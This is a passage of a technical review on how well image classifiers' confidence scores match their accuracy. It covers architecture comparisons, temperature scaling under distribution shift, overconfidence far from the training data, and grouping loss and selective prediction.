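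Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major determinant of calibration because neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families. They speculated that the built-in spatial assumptions of convolutional networks put them at a disadvantage. But the families also differed in training procedure, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of architecture.

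### Larger models did better on altered images

The researchers also tested the models on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, pixelation and compression, at five levels of severity. Error and ECE generally rose with severity. They rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling.

Within a family, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but usually better calibrated on heavily damaged images, especially after temperature scaling. An engineer who chose a small model for its low ECE on clean images would probably get less reliable probabilities on heavily damaged images than a larger model would give.

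Three further test sets gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a 50-layer ResNet misclassified them. If no other model had beaten a model on both error and ECE on ImageNet, none did on these sets either. Across all the altered datasets, ECE rose regularly with error, and a power law, ECE = a × errorᵏ, fitted the relationship well for some model families.

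### Underconfidence in the next generation

Hekler and colleagues compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, a 50-layer ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Swin is a transformer that applies self-attention within small windows. The researchers downloaded one set of trained weights for each model, fitted corrections on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest.

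ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Reliability diagrams showed that all three newer models tended to be underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%.

Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%. ConvNeXt's larger error before scaling therefore came mostly from general underconfidence, which a single temperature can correct. Temperature scaling barely improved the Swin Transformer's calibration. Spline calibration and an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on every architecture.

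On ImageNet-C (here with 19 types of corruption), the older models became more overconfident as severity rose, and their ECE increased. The newer models also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Accuracy usually drops faster than confidence when images become harder, which narrows the gap between them if the model starts out underconfident.

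The same process can make temperature scaling harmful. Suppose an underconfident two-class network has 90% accuracy and 80% confidence on clean images. The fitted temperature is 0.63, which raises its confidence to 90%. On damaged images, its accuracy and uncorrected confidence are both 70%, so it needs no correction. Dividing the logits by 0.63 raises its confidence there to 79%, making it overconfident by 9 points.

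Hekler and colleagues found that corrections most clearly worsened calibration in EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of severity and by 3.4 points at the fifth, and every other correction they tried also worsened its calibration at those levels. Corrections also made EVA's calibration worse on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. Even so, the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones after correction, including under severe shifts.

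### Medical images

The pattern on ImageNet did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four datasets: breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays of children, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. They replaced each network's last layer, trained that layer alone for several epochs, and then trained the whole network with lower learning rates for the early layers.

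The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. The researchers suggest that convolution suits the small local differences that matter in a diagnosis, but did not test this. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable corrections on these datasets, whereas splines and isotonic regression had been better on ImageNet.

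The ultrasound evidence is weak because the dataset has only 780 images. Even if all of them were used for testing, 15 equal bins would hold 52 each, and a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 4 points between confidence and accuracy by chance in a bin at 80% confidence. The retinal dataset (109,309 images) and the skin dataset (10,015) are larger, and the agreement across four kinds of image adds some support.

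When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The calibration of those two had resisted distribution shift on ImageNet, so that resistance cannot be a fixed property of the architecture. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

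Hekler and colleagues' results contradict the 2021 study much less than their paper suggests, because the two groups mostly tested different models. The 2021 study did not include ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA. Both groups tested a ViT, but with different weights and training, and neither found in it the strong underconfidence seen in ConvNeXt.

The method of measurement is an unlikely cause. The 2021 study used 100 bins and the 2025 study used 15, which its results section describes as equal-count and its methods section as equal-width. But the later result also held with 25 and 50 bins, and the difference between 9.4% and 3.8% is far larger than the sampling error on 45,000 images. The 2021 conclusions about families also barely depended on the measure.

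The two studies largely agree about calibration after temperature scaling. Both found recent, accurate models with an ECE of around 2% on ImageNet, and found such models better calibrated than older ones under distribution shift. They disagree about the outputs before scaling. The 2021 results suggested that calibration would keep improving as accuracy rose, but the newer models did not follow that pattern.

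Three candidate causes can be ruled out as the common factor in the underconfidence of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The ViT and ConvNeXt were pretrained on practically the same collection, known as ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k, so its size does not explain their difference in calibration. BEiT and EVA were pretrained by reconstructing hidden parts of images, but Hekler and colleagues list no such step for ConvNeXt. The three models also do not share an architecture, since ConvNeXt is convolutional and the other two are transformers. The rest of the training recipe is therefore the most plausible common cause, although three models are few and each might be underconfident for a different reason.

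### Label smoothing and mixup as the explanation

Label smoothing can produce this pattern. In the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only model family trained with label smoothing. It was strongly underconfident on ImageNet, and its ECE fell as the images became more damaged, as later happened with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with the severity of the damage, as it did for the other families in the study.

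Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of label smoothing by training EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with some smoothing always had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how severely the test images were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Smoothing had mostly lowered confidence by a fixed amount, which suited one level of corruption but not the others.

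A short calculation shows that the effect is large enough. Suppose that the true probability of the predicted class is p. With smoothed labels, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of

(1 − α) × p + α/K

With the common setting α = 0.1 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is about 0.9p, so a network that would otherwise be perfectly calibrated becomes underconfident by a tenth of its accuracy. At 86.2% accuracy, that is 8.6 points, compared with ConvNeXt's measured ECE of 9.4%.

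The match is suggestive, but it depends on ConvNeXt having been trained with that setting and on nothing else having changed its confidence much. Overfitting would have raised its confidence, and other parts of the training recipe may have lowered it. Hekler and colleagues did not vary any of these factors. They list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes and say that separating their effects would require large-scale training experiments.

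The ordinary ResNet that Müller and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 needed a temperature of 1.9, so it had a lot of overconfidence for label smoothing to reduce. When a network is less overconfident, label smoothing makes it underconfident, as in the earlier test on CIFAR-10. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) explains that most images in these benchmarks have one clear label, so soft labels train a network to be less sure of the right answer than it should be.

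Mixup also lowers confidence, since a network trained on blends of two classes is rarely trained to give one class nearly all the probability. Strong mixup had already made a ResNet underconfident on CIFAR-100. Chidambaram and Ge tried blending more than two images at a time and left those networks out of their main results because they were underconfident. None of these experiments used ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA, so they show only that mixup may contribute to underconfidence in those models.

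Training recipes have also changed for old architectures. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) proposes three recipes for the standard 50-layer ResNet, lasting 100, 300 or 600 epochs. They combine mixup with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, and replace the usual loss with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. If an image mixes a cat and a dog, the target is "yes" for both. This loss does not train the softmax probabilities directly, so their calibration has to be checked again. Two networks with the same name and number of layers can therefore differ in calibration because their training differed.

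### Thousands of architectures with the same training

Tao and colleagues check the role of architecture using a benchmark in which the networks within each part were trained the same way. One part contains 6,466 designs that connect their layers in different ways. The other contains 32,768 versions of a single design, one for every combination of eight possible widths in five places.

One study used automated search to find network designs with good calibration. One method, regularized evolution, repeatedly alters promising designs and keeps the better results. Searching for accuracy alone produced a network with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ECE of 4.2%. Weighting calibration three times as heavily as accuracy produced one with 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.9%. Random search did not improve ECE. For these small convolutional networks, choosing the architecture for its calibration barely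 reduced ECE, while fitting a temperature typically reduces it far more.

The search included only convolutional designs, so it doesn't refute the claim that transformers and MLP-Mixer have a calibration advantage over convolutional networks. Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned 11 transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken ImageNet. Their ranking by ECE on ImageNet was a poor predictor of their ranking on the other two datasets, and the convolutional networks showed the same inconsistency. These results make it risky to call any architecture well calibrated in general, and the medical results are a further reason for caution.

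They also found no general conflict between accuracy and calibration. Among CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated. Across all the networks, accuracy and calibration had no clear relation.

### What remains of the 2017 claim

The older description is still common. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the 2017 paper as establishing that modern networks are substantially more overconfident than earlier ones, and also mentions the better results for Vision Transformers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes modern accurate networks as "systematically overconfident" and transformers as inherently better calibrated than convolutional networks. "Inherently" goes beyond the evidence, given the results on medical images. No 2026 survey seems to repeat either large comparison on current models.

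Overconfidence has not disappeared. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that networks are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and become overconfident as training continues. Its experiments cover ResNet and DenseNet as well as ViT and the language models Llama and Qwen. Guo and colleagues observed that the logits keep growing after the network has learned the classes, and this mechanism evidently still operates in newer architectures when nothing restrains it.

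An engineer cannot tell from a network's date, size or accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Ordinary training on a limited dataset still tends to produce overconfidence, but a training recipe with strong smoothing can make the network underconfident instead. An engineer has to measure the direction of the error for each set of weights, using data from the intended use.

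## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Engineers often have no labelled data from the setting where a network will be used, so they fit the temperature on data similar to the training data and apply it to later inputs, such as scans from a new hospital or photographs taken in fog. Fitting the temperature this way does not guarantee that the network will be well calibrated on those inputs.

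### Why a fitted temperature may not transfer

Minimizing NLL makes the average loss implied by the predicted probabilities match the actual average loss, but only over the calibration set as a whole. The earlier two-class network had a margin of 4, an accuracy of 90%, and a best temperature of 1.82. If its margin fell to 3 and its accuracy to 70% in fog, its uncorrected confidence would be 0.95, which is 25 points too high. Dividing the margin by 1.82 would lower the confidence to 0.84, still 14 points too high. The right temperature for fog would be 3 / log(0.7/0.3), or 3.54.

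The old temperature would have stayed correct if fog had reduced the margin to 1.54. In this simple case, a temperature transfers only when the margin shrinks in proportion to the log-odds of a correct answer, and training on clear photographs doesn't ensure that this happens in fog.

### A comparison of seven methods

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how well confidence holds up as data drift away from the training set. They compared seven methods:

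- an ordinary network without correction
- the same kind of network with temperature scaling, fitted on familiar data
- an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting weights
- dropout that stays switched on after training, with the predictions averaged over many random runs
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each
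- dropout in the last layer only
- SVI in the last layer only

The image experiments used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The test images were corrupted in 16 ways, each at five intensities, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over those versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
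| No correction | 5.7% / 12.7% / 28.8% | 5.7% / 10.2% / 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% / 4.9% / 18.0% | 3.1% / 7.2% / 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% / 3.4% / 17.4% | 1.7% / 4.3% / 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% / 3.7% / 11.0% | 2.2% / 3.2% / 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on most corrupted images, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half. But the ECE after scaling rose steeply as the corruption grew more severe, and for a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 it was 18% or more. The ensemble's ECE rose much less, and the ensemble was also the most accurate method under shift.

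Ensembles have an advantage here because their members tend to disagree more on damaged images than on familiar ones, which lowers the averaged confidence. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to both kinds of image. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights. A single network with twice as many filters was no better under medium or heavy damage, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, but running five takes five times as much computation as running one.

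The best method varied with the setting. On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference (SVI) had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score when the images were heavily rotated or displaced. SVI was hard to train on larger problems.

Temperature scaling worsened calibration on shifted versions of the Criteo dataset, which has 37 million records of whether people clicked on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated the shift by replacing categories with random ones at a chosen rate. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE across the shifted versions from 9.7% to 11.3% and also worsened the Brier score. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this, as in the earlier example of an underconfident network on damaged images. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that recalibration also harmed the underconfident EVA under heavy corruption, whereas ConvNeXt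 remained underconfident at that level of corruption.

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, so any class it predicts is wrong and any confidence above zero is too high. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes absent from training. Even the best method, an ensemble, was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

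### Temperatures learned from several domains

Engineers who have labelled data from several settings can learn how the best temperature varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, give the example of a diagnostic model used in 20 hospitals that is about to go into use in a 21st. Each hospital is a domain. The method has three steps:

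1. Fit a separate temperature on the calibration data of each domain.
2. Run every calibration example through the network and record its features, the values just before the final layer. Use linear regression to predict the domain's temperature from these features.
3. For a new input, compute the features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

The third step doesn't require knowing which domain the input comes from. Yu and colleagues tested the method on corrupted ImageNet images, microscope images of cells from different experiments (RxRx1) and photographs of landmarks from different contributors (GLDv2). The table gives the average ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on domains not used to fit the temperatures.

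| Dataset | Domains for fitting / new domains | No correction | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 31 / 45 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| RxRx1 | 4 / 14 | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| GLDv2 | 30 / 14 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The ImageNet-C test is the easiest of the three because the fitting domains contained clean images and images with the least and most severe damage, so the new domains lay in between. RxRx1 is stronger evidence because its new domains came from separate experiments. On a minority of new domains, the predicted temperatures did slightly worse than a single temperature, which the averages don't show.

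Better calibration also made it possible to estimate accuracy without labels, since a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. On the new RxRx1 domains, the ResNet's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.8 points with predicted temperatures and by 13.7 points with a single temperature.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a learned correction can be from the best correction for the new domain:

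error on the new domain ≤ weighted average error on the known domains + ½ × (distance between the new domain and a mixture of the known ones) + joint error + sampling error

The joint error measures how well a single correction could work for both the mixture and the new domain. It depends on the new domain's labels, so an engineer without them cannot check that it is small. An engineer using the method therefore has to assume that the new hospital resembles some mixture of the old ones, both in its images and in the corrections they need. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call the requirement for several domains that reliably capture the coming shift "a highly impractical assumption".

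### Weighting the calibration set

A second approach needs labels from only one setting, plus unlabelled inputs from the new one. It assumes covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Let p(x) be the density of input x in the calibration data and q(x) its density in use. Then

average loss in use = average over the calibration data of w(x) × loss(x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

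so minimizing the weighted NLL gives a temperature suited to the new setting.

The earlier network gives every photograph a margin of 4 and is right on 98% of daytime photographs and 82% of night-time ones. If 90% of the calibration photographs show daytime, overall accuracy is 96.4% and the fitted temperature is 1.22. If 70% of the photographs in use will show night, each night photograph in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7 and each daytime photograph a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The weighted accuracy is 86.8%, and the fitted temperature rises to 2.12. Average confidence in use now matches accuracy, but the network is still overconfident at night and underconfident by day.

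The weights also make the estimate noisier. If 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a calibration set were taken at night and carry 70% of the total weight, the weighted set is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted examples by the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw².

With real images, nobody knows p(x) or q(x). Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the weights with a second classifier, called a source discriminator, which they train to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability g of coming from the calibration data, and both kinds are equally common in its training set, then

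w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1

A night photograph with g = 1/8 therefore gets a weight of 7.

The method requires that the calibration data cover every kind of input that will occur in use. If they contain no night photographs, no weighting can show how accurate the network is at night. Inputs that are very rare in the calibration data are nearly as much of a problem, because they need large weights. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the squared calibration error in use, in which the discriminator's mean squared error is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. For U = 7 the multiplier is 4,096. A discriminator whose probabilities are typically off by just 0.03 would then add 3.7 to the bound, although the squared calibration error can never exceed 2. The theorem shows that the method depends on the discriminator's accuracy and the largest weight, but it gives no useful guarantee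 for weights of that size.

To keep the weights small, Park and colleagues train a layer of features that makes the two settings hard for the discriminator to tell apart. They report better calibration than earlier methods under covariate shift. However, similar features do not ensure similar labels, and the method would fail if the same features indicated a benign tumour in one hospital and a malignant one in another.

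Later methods refine the weighting or try to avoid it. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) weights the ECE instead of the loss and adds steps to reduce the estimate's bias and variance. *PseudoCal* (2023) measures success against an "oracle", the temperature an engineer would fit if the new data had labels. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) proposes a label-free correction for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The correction is only as reliable as the separate estimate of accuracy it uses for the new setting.

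Label shift, in which classes become more or less common, calls for different procedures. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, the same scan can be more likely to show disease there, so the assumption of covariate shift fails. It is also difficult to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cautions that the failure of one weighting method does not prove that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, since the weights may have been poor.

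### Results on real shifts

Artificially corrupted images may poorly represent the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different stains on tissue slides and wildlife cameras in new places. They compared ten post-hoc calibration methods, including some designed for distribution shift.

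The most consistent method for single networks was ordinary temperature scaling with a small change to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the original calibration images. Although the textures were unrelated to mammograms or tissue slides, adding them lowered ECE under shift on all eight tasks. The modified temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which computes a separate temperature for each input and was designed for shifted data. Another such method, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature by how far an input's features lie from known examples. It helped considerably on mammograms, but it worsened some results on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

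On five of the eight tasks, methods that did better on shifted data tended to be worse calibrated on familiar data. A single temperature cannot avoid this trade-off if, for example, the network needs 1.8 in clear weather and 3.5 in fog.

Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were also better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of which correction was applied afterward. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks. Calibrating each member before averaging worked best on shifted data, while fitting the temperature after averaging was usually better on data like the training set. Calibrating the members first makes the ensemble slightly underconfident, so its confidence is closer to its accuracy when a shift lowers accuracy. Adding texture images to the calibration set often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered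 their confidence too far.

### Near certainty far from the training data

Many networks assign almost all the probability to one answer when an input is far enough from the training data, and no fixed temperature prevents this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

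Each unit is thus either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant:

logits = Vx + a

A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it.

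**Theorem.** Suppose that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, the confidence at αx approaches 1 as the scale α grows without limit.

The proof follows a ray from the origin through x:

1. The ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it, and there are finitely many regions. Beyond some distance, it therefore stays in a single region.
2. In that region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j).
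3. For almost every x, one class has the largest v_k·x without a tie. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to α.
4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with the sum over the other classes, and it tends to 1 as all the gaps grow.

The condition on V excludes regions where two classes' logits rise at exactly the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and know of no way to make training violate it deliberately. The theorem also covers convolution, skip connections, and average and max pooling, but not Vision Transformers, because self-attention is not piecewise linear.

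A one-dimensional example shows why temperature scaling doesn't help. Suppose the training inputs x lie between −10 and 10 and the gap between two classes' logits is 0.1x, even far outside that range.

| x | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 200 | Above 0.99999999 | 0.99995 |

At the edge of the data, x = 10, the network's confidence is a reasonable 0.73. At x = 100 it is nearly 1, even though there is no training data there. With a temperature of 2, the network still reaches that same confidence, but at x = 200. A single fitted temperature cannot keep confidence low far from the data, although a temperature that grew with distance could.

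Not every classifier is overconfident on inputs far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all the logits approach zero far from the data, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

### Whether such inputs occur

One objection is that extremely distant inputs are rare in practice. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an input cannot move arbitrarily far along a ray and remain an image. Hein and colleagues concede that this keeps their theorem from applying directly to images, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes the limit. Other data have no natural bound. For example, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large, although a simple range check would catch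 that mistake.

Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect persists within the range of valid images. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed for a CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. They then lowered every value above the valid maximum to that maximum, and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. A factor of 8 pushes about seven-eighths of the values to the maximum, so these images are mostly white with scattered dots, and a camera would seldom produce them.

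Overconfidence on more ordinary unfamiliar images is the greater practical concern and doesn't depend on the theorem. The same network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters.

### Remedies for distant inputs

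Hein and colleagues propose training the network to be uncertain on noise. In their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, made from random values or from training images with their pixels shuffled. The loss is

training loss = NLL on real images + average log-confidence on noise images

The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

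A network trained this way can still be confident on images very close to the noise. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalizes the highest confidence it finds. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
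| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

ACET did not reduce accuracy, and it also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which were not used in training. But it made no difference to confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. Training on noise lowers confidence on images that look nothing like the training set, but has little effect on confidence when ordinary photographs show unfamiliar objects.

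ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem, and called for networks with provably low confidence far from the data. Meinke and Hein sought such a guarantee in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019).

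Another remedy is to average predictions over uncertain weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that approximate normal distributions over the weights, even in the last layer alone, prevent arbitrarily high confidence. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the slope is estimated as 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that 84% of plausible slopes are positive. Far to the right, positive slopes give near certainty for one class and negative slopes give near certainty for the other, so the averaged confidence approaches 0.84 instead of 1.

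This protection far from the training data doesn't guarantee good calibration on moderately shifted data. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, last-layer SVI, a different approximation of the same kind, had a median ECE of 13.5% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than the uncorrected network's 12.7%.

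## Why a calibrated score can still be of little use

In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Nobody could use the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella, because they are the same on wet days and dry ones. A classifier can have the same problem. Martin-Maroto and colleagues point out that if every prediction has a confidence equal to the classifier's overall accuracy, the ECE is zero with any number of bins. The confidence then does not help identify which predictions are wrong.

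### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Unlike the ECE, the Brier score does distinguish this forecaster from a better one. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. For yes-or-no events, and counting only one of the two classes,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities and announces f_k on a share w_k of the days. Let o_k be the frequency of rain on those days and o the frequency over all days, called the base rate. Then

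calibration error = Σ w_k (f_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ w_k (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort the days into groups with different frequencies of rain, and it is zero for anyone who always predicts the base rate. The refinement part described earlier is uncertainty minus resolution.

With a base rate of 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.25. The table compares three forecasters. The second and third sort the days into the same two groups, and it rains on 90% of the days in one group and 10% in the other.

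| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 or 0.01, equally often | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

The third forecaster is overconfident but far more useful than the first, who has the lower ECE. A user could remove the third forecaster's calibration error by reading 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.01 as 0.1. No such rule could make the first forecaster's numbers informative, because recalibration cannot add resolution.

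### Grouping loss

A forecaster with some resolution may still give the same probability to cases that differ. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated cancer test that assigns a group of people a probability of 0.6. Because the test is calibrated, 60% of the group have cancer. But the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other, in which case the score differs by 0.4 from the cancer rate in each half.

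They call the cost of such differences the grouping loss. For the Brier score,

grouping loss = average of (true probability − frequency among cases with the same score)²

expected Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the loss that a forecaster would still incur if they knew every true probability. Suppose the true chance of rain in the town is 0.9 on half of the days and 0.1 on the other half. The constant forecaster's score of 0.25 is then the sum of a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.09.

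High accuracy does not rule out a grouping loss. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, when the true probability is 0.55 in half the cases and 0.85 in the other half. The classifier is calibrated, and class 1 is the best prediction in every case, but every probability is off by 0.15. The earlier day-and-night network had the same problem after temperature scaling. Its confidence was 0.90 throughout, but its accuracy was 98% by day and 82% at night.

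Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration error because nobody observes the true probability of a single case, only its label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the test cases into bins by score.
2. On half of the data, fit a decision tree that splits each bin into regions with different accuracies. The tree uses the network's features.
3. On the other half, measure the accuracy in each region and compute how much it varies within the bin.
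4. Subtract the variation expected from chance and the variation caused by pooling slightly different scores in one bin.

If a bin with a confidence of 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, it contributes 0.01 to the estimated loss. This estimate does not capture differences within each region, so the true loss may be larger.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 pretrained image networks. On ImageNet-R, the set of drawings, toys and other renditions, most had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, a small ConvNeXt was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of each bin and underconfident in the other. A large Vision Transformer with slightly better accuracy had less grouping loss. Judging by the images in each region, the splits seemed to depend on how realistic a picture was or what kind of rendition it showed.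 Recalibration did not change the estimates of grouping loss.

They found similar effects on corrupted photographs, but little or none on the ordinary ImageNet validation images. Likewise, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but no detectable loss on the five it had been tuned on. On familiar data, a calibrated confidence may therefore be close to the true probability for most cases, although a near-zero lower bound on grouping loss does not prove this. Under distribution shift, recalibrating on labelled data from the new setting can correct the average and still leave large errors on particular kinds of input.

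### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

The 100 predictions from the opening example give two points on the curve. If the classifier answers only the 60 cases where its confidence is 0.95, coverage is 60% and risk is 20%. If it answers all 100, risk is 26%. If its confidence were the same in every case, it would have to choose the cases at random, so its expected risk would be 26% at any coverage.

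The curve depends only on which predictions are correct and how they rank by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling preserves that ranking, so the curve is unchanged. With more classes, it can reorder some predictions, but the effect is usually small. Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on several networks and found that a temperature fitted on held-out data made it slightly harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Even a temperature chosen on the test set barely helped.

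Minderer and colleagues asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more in this setting. They compared two ResNets from the BiT family on ImageNet. The larger one misclassified 8 percentage points fewer images, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. Each abstention had a fixed cost, and each misclassification had a higher one. The researchers varied the ratio of these costs and the share of images on which the networks abstained. Up to an abstention rate of 70%, the more accurate network had the lower cost at every cost ratio tested. The same was true in the other model families. The researchers concluded that for these models and costs an engineer should choose the most accurate model, but cautioned that real costs are more complicated.

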